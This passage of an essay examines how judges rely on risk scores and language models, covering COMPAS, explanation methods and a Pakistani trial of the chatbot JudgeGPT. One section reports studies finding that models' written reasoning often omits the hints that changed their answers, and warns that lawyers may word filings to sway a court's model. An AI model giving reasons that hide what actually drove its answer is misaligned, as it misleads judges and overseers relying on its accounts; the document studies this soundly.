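People who see advice only after forming their own opinion may also become attached to that opinion. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, participants watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk to each other before choosing whether to cooperate. An algorithm flagged videos in which it predicted that cooperation or defection was likely. Participants relied on these flags significantly less when they saw them after the video instead of before it. The algorithm predicted the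 contestants' behaviour better than the participants did, so those who saw the flags afterwards made less use of good advice.

A recorded first estimate could still be useful to an appeal court. The trial judge in Loomis said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could check this. If he had written down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, the appeal court could have compared it with the final sentence. But a judge who knows that others may read her first estimate might be less willing to depart from it, even when the score gives her good reason to.

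Agudo and colleagues suggest having the AI give a second opinion after the human decides, with an independent person or committee examining any disagreement. This might suit a parole board that has weeks to decide, but it would be hard to arrange for bail hearings that last only minutes.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system could also withhold advice that would probably not help. In Noti and Chen's experiment, 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers each forecast the risk that each of 50 defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Under selective advice, the worker answered first. A second model, trained on 6,250 earlier forecasts by other people, then used that answer, the tool's estimate and the facts of the case to decide whether to show the estimate. It did so only if the estimate was likely to be more accurate than the worker's answer. The model showed the estimate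 in 37% of cases, and its decisions to show or withhold it were correct 74% of the time.

The scores below use the same formula as Green and Chen's, in which a perfect forecast scores 1.

| When people saw the tool's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after answering first | 0.770 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

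The last row is a theoretical limit, because reaching it would require knowing what each defendant went on to do. Selective advice did significantly better than constant advice, but its score was still low. The defendants came from the same set of 300 that Green and Chen used. Answering "30%" for everyone in that set would have scored about 0.78.

Noti and Chen also report that people with selective advice scored 0.62 on a second measure, against about 0.60 for the tool. This measure subtracts the size of the error, rather than its square, from 1. The result is weak evidence of skill because the measure rewards extreme answers. Someone who answered "0%" every time would have scored about 0.67.

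Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Among defendants who attended court and were not arrested, people with selective advice wrongly rated 22.9% as high risk (a forecast above 30%), compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they failed to identify 51.4% of those who missed court or were arrested, up from 41.8%. If about a third of defendants fail in one of these ways, as in this data, selective advice produces roughly 100 fewer false alarms and 30 more missed failures per thousand defendants. This is an improvement only if a court considers a missed failure less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

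People gave the advice more weight when they saw it less often. On average, they moved 81% of the way from their first answer to the tool's estimate when the tool showed advice selectively, but only 32% when it always showed advice. The quality of the selected advice may not explain this difference, because people who saw advice at random moved almost as far, 77%. If a court's system showed advice in the wrong cases, its errors could influence judges more than those of a tool that always shows advice.

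Under constant advice, the tool also influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race, as it had in Green and Chen's experiments. This difference disappeared under selective advice. Fogliato and colleagues did not find the racial difference in their experiment, so it may depend on how researchers present the task.

This system would be harder for a court to set up than a warning. Judges would have to enter numerical forecasts, and the court would need past forecasts with known outcomes to train the second model. Those outcomes would be missing for people whom judges had detained. Judges would also learn that a blank screen means the system has little to add, which might make them more confident in their own forecast even when the model wrongly shows nothing.

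### Written reasons for an override

Some courts require a judge to give a reason if she departs from a recommendation. This makes overriding the advice more costly than following it. As before, let *q* be the probability, in her opinion, that the advice is wrong, and *L* the loss from following wrong advice. Let *M* be the loss from overriding right advice and *k* the burden of giving a reason. She overrides when

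*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *M* + *k*

If *L* and *M* are both 100 and the judge needs no reason, she overrides the advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If *k* is 20, she overrides only when *q*, the probability she assigns to the advice being wrong, is above 60%. When *q* is between 50% and 60%, she follows advice she believes is probably wrong.

This could still improve decisions if her doubts are usually mistaken, as they seem to have been for most of the mid-Atlantic judges who overrode their algorithm. Having to write down her reason might also make her notice that it is weak. But if she is in a hurry, she may skip the override even when she has a good reason, and an innocent explanation for missed hearings would then not help the defendant.

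The closest experimental evidence on requiring judges to justify overrides comes from a study of payments. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that paying people for accurate predictions, or for avoiding a particular kind of error, did not make them more responsive to a machine's advice. Paying them to follow the advice did, whether or not following it was wise. A duty to justify overrides would probably also increase agreement, because a penalty for departing from advice resembles a reward for following it. The experiment did not ask anyone to write reasons, so it could not show whether writing them improves judgment.

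RisCanvi seems to fit this prediction. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that Catalan officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and a second person must approve any change to its rating. Only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk reoffend, a figure that officials do not see when they use the tool. But the approval rule may not cause the high agreement. Officials help choose the information the system uses, so they can influence a rating before they need to override it. Many of the ratings they confirm may also be correct.

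People have overridden algorithmic advice even when they needed approval or had to give a reason. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation in the highest-risk cases, yet they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Judges in Kentucky had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation for lenient bail, but it could be two words long, and they overrode about half of these recommendations. Albright's data cannot show how much this small requirement contributed to the rise in releases.

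Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them. Without more evidence, a court cannot know whether discouraging overrides would help.

A court could avoid favouring the tool by requiring the judge to give reasons whether or not she follows the recommendation. The burden *k* would appear on both sides of the rule and cancel out, so she would again override whenever she thought the advice was probably wrong. Wisconsin's requirement is close to this, since a judge who considers a COMPAS score must state what else supports the sentence, whether or not the sentence fits the score. The judge would have to write more in every case, and one with a long list of bail hearings may use a stock phrase for most of them.

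## Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

A judge can use an explanation to correct a tool's mistake only if the explanation is faithful to the tool's calculation. If a report attributes a score to a missed hearing when it really came from the defendant's age, a judge who learns that the defendant attended will discount the score, even though the hearing had no effect on it. The risk of this error depends on whether the designer prints the calculation itself, computes an explanation afterwards, or has a language model write one.

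### A printed calculation

The PSA calculates its scores from its points table, so the table shows exactly what the tool counts. If the court's records wrongly list a pending charge, a judge with the table can subtract the points for it and look up the corrected scores.

The table doesn't show why the factors have those weights. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers seem to have rounded odds ratios to whole numbers. An odds ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles the odds of the outcome. If two factors had odds ratios of 1.6 and 2.4, both would get 2 points, and a judge couldn't tell from the table that one predicts much better than the other. The table also doesn't show why a factor predicts arrest. People who have served a sentence may commit more crimes, or police may watch them more closely. A judge might hold the crimes against a defendant but not the extra police attention.

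The points table also doesn't cover the release matrix, so a judge can't tell from the table whether the local committee chose Level 1 because reminders were enough or because the county couldn't afford closer monitoring.

A readable calculation can also start from a wrong fact. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. A faithful explanation would have displayed the wrong entry, but somebody would still have had to compare it with his record to catch the error.

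### Two accounts of one score

For a complex model, designers usually compute an explanation after the model produces its output. Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same score, even when each is applied correctly.

A hypothetical tool uses only age to estimate risk. It starts everyone at 20% and adds 20 percentage points for people under 25. Half of past defendants were under 25, so the average estimate is 30%. Among those under 25, 80% had a recent arrest, compared with 20% of older defendants. A judge sees an estimate of 40% for a 23-year-old with a recent arrest and wants to know why it is 10 points above average.

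One method is to change the defendant's facts and rerun the tool. Replacing his age with the ages of past defendants lowers the estimate by 10 points, to 30% on average. Removing the arrest doesn't change the estimate, so by this method age accounts for all 10 points.

Another method asks what someone would expect the tool's estimate to be if she knew only some of his facts. Among people with a recent arrest, 80% are under 25, so their average estimate is

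0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

Learning about the arrest raises the expected estimate by 6 points, and then learning his age adds another 4. In the opposite order, age adds 10 points and the arrest adds nothing. The method averages each fact's contribution across the two orders.

| Method | Age | Recent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a fact and rerun the tool | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Work out what each fact leads one to expect | +7 | +3 | +10 |

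Both are versions of Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a total among its contributors. Suppose the arrest turns out to belong to another man with the same name. A judge who had read the second row would take 3 points off the defendant's score, but the tool would still give the defendant 40%. Only the first row describes what the tool does when a fact changes, but the two would look equally authoritative on a judge's screen. A court could find out how the correction affects the score by correcting the record and running the tool again.

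### The dispute over COMPAS

Outsiders cannot rerun COMPAS because its formula is secret. They can only study old scores, and the defendants' age, race and criminal record are correlated. The news organisation ProPublica did this with data from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants even after allowing for age, sex and record.

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that this result came from a wrong assumption about age. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. The researchers tested this equation by looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests, whose scores depend on little except age. If the equation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line.

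On the raw scale that COMPAS uses before converting scores to 1–10, the general reoffending score falls with age along a curve, by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. A straight line through this curve is too low for the youngest defendants. Because black defendants in the data were younger on average, a statistical model that assumes a straight line can attribute part of the shortfall to race. As in the invented example, race can then appear to affect the score because it is correlated with age, which does affect it.

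Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. With the most accurate of four methods, the typical error was 0.506 when the model included race and 0.520 when it didn't. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal record are taken into account. The evidence for this is limited, because including race helped slightly with all four methods and the researchers had none of the answers to the questions on work, education and drug use. Their result also covers only what the score depends on, and doesn't measure whether its errors differ by race. In the same county's data, black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to have high scores.

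Northpointe replied that its equation was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that practitioners or reporters might also mistake the printed equation for the actual calculation. They have a point, since a judge who relied on the official guide would have had an explanation that did not match how the score was calculated.

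But the company's reply also exposed a weakness in the reconstruction. The researchers had found that criminal record seemed to have little effect on the general score. Northpointe pointed out that they had used charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found that criminal record had a somewhat clearer effect. In their first analysis, careful outsiders using public data had underestimated a factor that any judge would want to know about.

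The number of inputs is disputed. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant, Northpointe's trading name, claims in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the other items concern an offender's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 items behind the violence score. Part of the difference may come from counting groups of questions as single inputs. The number of inputs affects how often typing errors matter. At the 1% error rate per item that Rudin assumed, 73% of reports would contain a mistake if 130 items were relevant, 23% if 26 were, and 6% if six were.

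*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that a simple linear formula could predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This is a good reason to ask whether courts need a secret tool, but it doesn't show how COMPAS works, because two formulas can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for many individuals.

Secrecy can also make a known error impossible to correct. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Finding the error didn't help him without COMPAS's weights, although in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court had treated the chance to check one's answers as an adequate safeguard.

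Questionnaires are often easy to obtain, even for secret tools. The Appeal's *risk assessment explained* points out that the weights are often the least transparent part. Northpointe maintains that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. They also explain why a judge needs the weights. If she learns that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme, she can't sensibly set this against his age and record without knowing how much those already count in the score.

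Full disclosure of the weights would still leave out a value judgment about where to set the cut-off. COMPAS ranks people in tenths against a reference group, so scores of 4 or more cover about 70% of that group, however many of its members reoffend. In a sample of 1,440 Broward County defendants, 514 reoffended within two years. A judge who jailed everyone with a score of 4 or more would have jailed 577 people who didn't reoffend and released 73 who did. With a cut-off of 7, she would have jailed 239 who didn't reoffend and released 275 who did. The company leaves the cut-off to its users, but neither the score nor even a perfectly faithful list of factors shows a judge how many errors of each kind her choice would produce.

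### Testing a language model's reasons

A language model generates a rationale the same way it generates an answer, so the rationale is not a record of the computation. It may describe what led to the answer, or only give a plausible argument for an answer that other factors produced.

To test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones, researchers ask it a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the reasoning was faithful about the hint in 25% of those cases.

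*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early study of whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. In one test, the researchers gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, which made the models more likely to choose A on new questions. They read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong option.

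Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still omit what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a judge can't assume that a thorough rationale gives the real reasons. Newer models have since replaced both and may have different rates.

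These hints were easy to use without step-by-step reasoning. The research organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, used more complicated hints and found that when a model had to work through a hint to use it, its written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. This is more reassuring for a long calculation of damages than for a defendant's address or a prosecutor's choice of adjective, which could influence a draft without any such reasoning.

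The tests used general questions, mostly multiple choice, and examined the reasoning written before the answer. A judge may see only a draft written afterwards, which could omit a factor that the earlier reasoning mentioned. A model that passes the test for one cue may still fail it for others. A court could run its own test by submitting the same case file twice, with one legally irrelevant detail changed the second time.

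The cue might also be deliberate. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) warn in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that lawyers will try to word their submissions so that a court's language model favours their side. If the model's draft doesn't mention the wording that influenced it, neither the judge nor the other side can object to that wording.

### Does legal doctrine control the outcome?

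Engel and his co-authors tested whether legal doctrine could keep such influences in check. They asked language models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had decided 13 freedom of assembly cases and to give reasons. The models received the Court's short summary of the facts, and some also received legal material. The table shows average results for five models from three companies and DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

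| Material given with the facts | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| Outline of the legal test | 74.9% |
| Relevant passages from the Court's guide to its case law | 80.2% |
| A map linking legal concepts, questions and precedents | 87.2% |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90.1% |
| Passages and map, combined into a plan for the case | 95.6% |

The models did better when they had more legal material, and because the researchers changed nothing else, this suggests that doctrine affected the outcomes and not just how the models justified them. But the outline of the legal test, which set out how to structure the reasons, made no significant difference. Every model had to justify its answer, even in the first row, so the experiment doesn't show what a duty to give reasons achieves by itself.

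With 13 cases, each case accounts for almost 8 percentage points of a single model's score. Some models' training data may also have included the Court's decisions. Engel and colleagues therefore included two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided any of the cases, and these improved too. However, the guide is a 2025 edition and may discuss some of the test cases, and GPT-5, whose training data are more recent, wrote the combined plans. The older models could therefore have benefited indirectly from knowledge of the actual decisions.

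The quality of the reasons was a poor indicator of whether the outcome was right. Engel and colleagues had language models grade each draft on points such as legal accuracy and use of precedent, then combined the grades with measures of how well the draft used its sources. Drafts with higher combined scores were more often correct when written without added material but, if anything, slightly less often correct when written with passages from the guide. At its higher level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 was correct 85% of the time without the passages and 54% with them, a drop that a judge could not have detected from reading a well-cited draft.

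The study also reports a measure called faithfulness, but uses the term in a different sense, for whether the retrieved text supports the claims in the draft. This is a useful check for invented law, but a draft could pass it in every sentence even if its conclusion depended on a cue it never mentions. A court that buys such a system should ask the supplier which kind of faithfulness its figures measure.

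### Judges rationalise too

Judges don't always give their real reasons, so it may seem unfair to demand faithful ones from a machine. Legal realists have long argued that judges often use doctrine to justify decisions they reached on other grounds. Some political scientists go further and explain rulings mainly by judges' political preferences. Engel and colleagues cite research suggesting that lower courts write more complicated reasons when they want to hide a disagreement with the US Supreme Court. In the 1975 bail study mentioned earlier, judges claimed to weigh many factors but mostly followed the prosecutor.

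A judicial opinion mainly sets out the grounds on which the law permits the decision, rather than reporting what went on in the judge's mind. It lets the losing party see why they lost and helps later courts treat similar cases alike. An appeal court usually asks whether the judge applied the right law, whether the evidence supports her findings, and whether her reasons can justify the result. It seldom asks whether those reasons led her to the decision, so a judge who dislikes a defendant but writes a sound opinion will usually be upheld.

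These checks still limit what a judge can do. If no respectable argument supports the result she wants, she may have to give it up. The opinion also commits her, since lawyers will quote it to her in the next similar case. Engel and colleagues point out that a language model has no reputation to protect and does not fear reversal. It may produce an equally fluent opinion for the other side an hour later. A hidden bias in a widely used model could also affect thousands of cases in many courts, rather than only the cases in one judge's courtroom.

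An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the judge can check the argument herself. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an AI's answer. A judge doesn't need to know whether a lawyer believes the brief, because she can read the statute and the precedents. Similarly, if a model drafts an argument that a claim is out of time, and the dates and the limitation period are correct, it doesn't matter how the model reached that conclusion.

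Checking that a rationale is legally sound gives a judge less protection against hidden reasons in sentencing and bail, where the law often permits several outcomes, than on a point of law. Suppose an offence carries two to six years, and a model drafts a five-year sentence for a man from a poor district. When only his address is changed, it drafts a four-year sentence. Both drafts cite the seriousness of the offence and his record, and both would survive an appeal. The judge could check every line of the first draft without discovering that his address had added a year.

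A machine's reasons are easier to test than a judge's in one respect, because the same case can be run again. Nobody could repeat Loomis's sentencing hearing without the COMPAS score to see whether the score had made a difference. A court can give a model the same file many times, with and without the address, and compare the drafts. It needs more than one pair of drafts because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Someone also has to suspect that the address matters to think of testing it.

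## Reasons written by language models in judges' chambers

A judge who receives a risk score still has to write her own ruling. A language model can propose an outcome and write a legal argument for it, which she can paste into the ruling. The argument may not reflect how the model reached the outcome, but she can still use it if it is sound. She has to check it carefully to know whether it is, and researchers know much more about how often judges use language models than about how well they check the results.

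### How many judges use them

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed US federal judges in December 2025. They emailed 502 judges, chosen at random within each type of court, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 62% had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey in their work, and 22% used one weekly or daily.

The low response rate makes the share of judges who have used AI very uncertain. In the survey, 69 judges reported using it. If none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used it, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Judges who are curious about AI may have been more willing to answer, while others may not have wanted to admit to using it.

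Most of the reported use was for research. The table gives the share of judges who reported using AI for some of the listed tasks.

| Task | Judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Each of the last two figures represents two judges, so few federal judges seem to draft rulings with AI themselves. But using AI for legal research can also influence a ruling, because a summary of the case law may favour one side.

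Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 40% said their staff used it for legal research. That figure may be too low, because several judges didn't know what their staff did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 45.5% said their court administration had not offered any training. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake.

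That clerk had her own memo to compare with the AI's, but other chambers have been less careful. According to the news site PYMNTS, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors. A judge can therefore sign reasons written by a model she has never used.

### A national trial in Pakistan

The largest study of judges using a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026). It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers developed with the country's Federal Judicial Academy using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Before answering, JudgeGPT searches 129,235 rulings and statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question. Its answers include footnotes that link to these passages.

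The 1,559 participating judges came from 118 district courts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers divided them into three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access with general course | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| No access | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute online lectures over three weeks, with homework. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's answers against the original sources. Since the judges without access also took a course, attending lectures cannot alone explain any difference between the groups.

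The groups in the table are less comparable than they appear. According to the trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and randomisation determined only whether they would receive the chatbot and course then or in September. The two smaller groups started in February 2025, alongside the last 218 judges to receive targeted training. Only those 218 seem to have been directly randomised against the smaller groups. Among them, the estimated rise in frequent AI use was 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with 21 points among the judges who trained first.

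Targeted training was associated with much heavier use of the chatbot. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 requests, while judges with access and the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of the difference arose because homework in the targeted course required AI, but the gap kept growing after the course ended.

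### More cases resolved

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, one fifth, resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have if no judges had received them. The increase equals 6.3% of the average district's total.

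The effect is surprisingly large. An average district has about 20 judges, so if a fifth were trained, each of those four would account for roughly 450 extra cases. The average judge in the trial reported deciding 115 cases a month, or 1,380 a year, so trained judges would have had to increase their output by about a third using a chatbot that they opened about three times every two weeks.

The data may also contain errors. In the paper's summary statistics, the share of trained judges in a district averages 1.68 and reaches 48, although a share cannot be more than 1. This could be a mistake only in the table, but if the same figures went into the main calculation, a few unusual districts could have strongly influenced the result. The estimate did stay positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, which is somewhat reassuring. The chatbot plausibly helped judges resolve more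 cases, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and so is the researchers' estimate that courts saved $38.50 for every dollar spent on it.

### Whether the rulings were better

Faster rulings could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. In the median district, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. The researchers don't yet know how many appealed rulings higher courts will overturn, because those decisions can take years.

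A low appeal rate is a poor test of a tool that writes persuasive reasons. If a ruling is wrong but well argued, the losing side may conclude that an appeal is hopeless. Fewer appeals could therefore mean better decisions, or equally good decisions with more convincing explanations.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 written opinions from judges in the trial, though their main comparisons cover at most 259 judges. Opinions by judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-written, but were about as long and as readable as before. A language model compared each judge's later opinions with the earlier ones on qualities such as clarity and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in 42% of comparisons for judges without access and in about 59% for judges with targeted training.

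Two Pakistani lawyers rated a sample of the same pairs. They agreed with the model's preference 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model's ratings were roughly as reliable as a lawyer's. But the improvement could be due to chance, since one of the paper's statistical tests gives a *p*-value of 0.19. The judges also supplied the opinions through their courses and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

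Even a real improvement in the opinions would not show that the decisions were better. Someone who reads an opinion without the case file can't tell whether it leaves out a witness who contradicted the judge's account. In Engel and colleagues' experiment on human rights cases, well-supported drafts were not reliably more likely to reach the right outcome.

The trial was designed to measure productivity. It cannot isolate the influence of the chatbot's reasons, because every judge with access could read full answers with footnotes and no group received only the chatbot's conclusion. The researchers didn't plant errors in the answers or establish which rulings were correct, so a judge who adopted a bad argument would count as having resolved a case, just like a judge who spotted it.

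### What judges asked the chatbot to do

The chat logs give some idea of how much of their thinking judges delegated to the language model. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the requests by what the judge seemed to want. The table shows the average share of each type of request for 805 judges, with paraphrased examples.

| Purpose of the request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 54.8% | Find precedents for dismissing an injunction application |
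| Substantive delegation | 18.1% | Say whether a man accused of smuggling is entitled to bail |
| A task that the judge had already specified | 17.2% | Simplify this judgment for the people in the case |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 3.8% | Assess this draft |

About a fifth of requests were substantive delegation, in which the judge supplied the facts and asked for the outcome, the reasoning or the whole opinion, with little other guidance. In the smuggling example, the judge mentioned that an investigator had inserted the man's name into the case, and asked the chatbot whether the man should get bail. The categories describe only the request, so the judge may have disagreed with the answer. The paper does not compare what the chatbot recommended with what judges ordered.

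Accounts differ on how training changed this. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* similarly reports that trained judges were more likely to decide for themselves and use the chatbot only to write up their reasoning. Mehmood and colleagues more cautiously suggest that training increased the share of requests in which the judge had already reached a conclusion. Training also led judges to use the chatbot more for editing and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer.

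Targeted training may have increased the number of delegated requests even if it reduced their share. Judges who received it sent more than 200 requests each on average, so if a fifth were delegation, they averaged at least 40 delegated requests each. Judges who took the general course averaged fewer than 50 requests of any kind. Unless at least four out of five of those were delegation, targeted training increased the number of times a judge asked the chatbot to do the central part of the job.

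Having the judge decide first also has a drawback. A judge who writes her own opinion may find that she can't justify the result she wanted. If a chatbot writes it, she may never run into this difficulty, because a language model will usually produce some argument for the conclusion it is given. In one logged request, a judge told JudgeGPT to rewrite an order in light of a particular precedent and to stress that the court could no longer hear the case. The judge kept control of the decision but may have lost a chance to notice if it was wrong.

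New York's court guidance lets judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Drafting and judgment are hard to separate when a judge tests her conclusion partly by drafting.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The best evidence on which features of a model's answer make people trust it comes from general users, not judges. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers attributed to a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers, some right and some wrong, using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, meaning supporting details, and whether it had links to sources.

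| What the answer included | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links to sources | People relied on it more, but the effect was smaller | People relied on it less |

The explanations thus had the effect the authority view predicts, while the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so a judge who receives a well-explained answer may stop investigating sooner.

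People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The contradictory explanations exposed the error, as supporters of displayed reasons hope. But only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result rests on very few examples. The result may also become less useful as models improve, since a better model could contradict itself less often and still reach wrong conclusions.

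These results fit the earlier rule about when a judge checks advice, because a link makes checking easier and a contradiction makes the judge doubt the advice more.

Contradictions between answers are harder to see, because a judge who asks once receives only one answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes research by Carissa Chen, who put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She concluded that the models' answers were inconsistent over time and partly arbitrary. Her study did not examine how people respond to the models, but Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and some trusted it less when it answered inconsistently. A court could therefore run each question several times and show the judge any disagreement.

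Another option is to ask the model for the best argument on each side, which would resemble what a judge hears from lawyers. Bansal and colleagues found that a similar display did not make their lay participants significantly more accurate, but judges have far more practice weighing opposing arguments and might do better.

### Are citations easier to check than a score?

A citation gives the judge something specific to look up, unlike a bare risk score. But a legal argument contains several kinds of claim, and a citation helps the judge check only some of them. The table illustrates this with an invented draft refusing bail.

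| Claim in the draft | How the judge can check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | Look it up | Very little |
| The case held what the draft claims | Read the case | A later court may have limited it |
| The accused missed a hearing | Consult the court file | He may have been in hospital |
| No binding precedent favours release | Repeat the legal research | The new search may also miss one |
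| He is likely to flee | Nothing settles this on the day | The forecast |

A judge can check the first two claims more easily than anything behind a secret risk score. The third is like a line in a risk report's list of factors. The last is as uncertain as the risk score itself, however many cases the draft cites. In bail and sentencing, then, a language model can present an uncheckable forecast alongside law that a judge can check, and the correct law may make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

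The fourth claim is the hardest to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that appear in a draft, such as an invented case, from omissions. Someone can check citations and quotations against a legal database, but nothing in the text reveals a missing precedent. To find one, the judge has to redo the research she used the tool to avoid. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, cites a judge there who sees AI-assisted filings that overlook binding appellate decisions as a major problem.

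JudgeGPT instructs its model to cite only the cases it has been given, which should reduce invented citations but doesn't prevent relevant cases from being missed. The model receives only ten passages from a collection of 129,235 documents, and a keyword search can miss an important case that uses different words. A judge who checks every footnote and finds it accurate might reasonably feel more confident, even if the search ranked the decisive case eleventh and the model never received it.

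Checking the draft also takes time. The judges in the Pakistani trial reported doing 16.2 hours of legal research and writing a week and deciding 115 cases a month, which works out to about 37 minutes of research and writing per case. Opinions by judges without JudgeGPT contained an average of about seven references to statutes and precedents. If each reference took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 35 minutes. Familiar statutes would take less time and unfamiliar cases more, but a judge who checked everything would have little time left for the rest of the research and writing.

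Judges may therefore leave many footnotes unopened. The platform records described by Mehmood and colleagues cover logins and conversations, but not how often judges opened a source. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which people rarely clicked the links. In their own experiment, links reduced reliance on wrong answers, but the participants had no other work to do, unlike a judge with a hundred cases to finish that month.

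If one lawyer's brief leaves out an important precedent, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to point it out. Nobody does this for a draft that a judge obtains privately from a chatbot. The judge can compare the draft with the lawyers' briefs, which may cite the missing precedent, but the lawyers can't respond to an argument they have never seen.

Little is known about how often judges catch these errors. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. In studies that Williams cites, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. Newer versions may be more accurate, but a court can't determine from a lower error rate how many of the remaining errors will end up in rulings.

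Researchers could test how a model's reasons affect judges' decisions by giving judges a case file and the model's proposed outcome, and showing only some of them the reasons. Some of the reasons would cite an invented case, and others would cite only real cases but omit the precedent that should decide the matter. The omission would be the more revealing test, because judges without reasons would have to do their own research and might find the precedent, while judges with well-cited reasons might see no need to look for it.

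## What reasons do for defendants and the public

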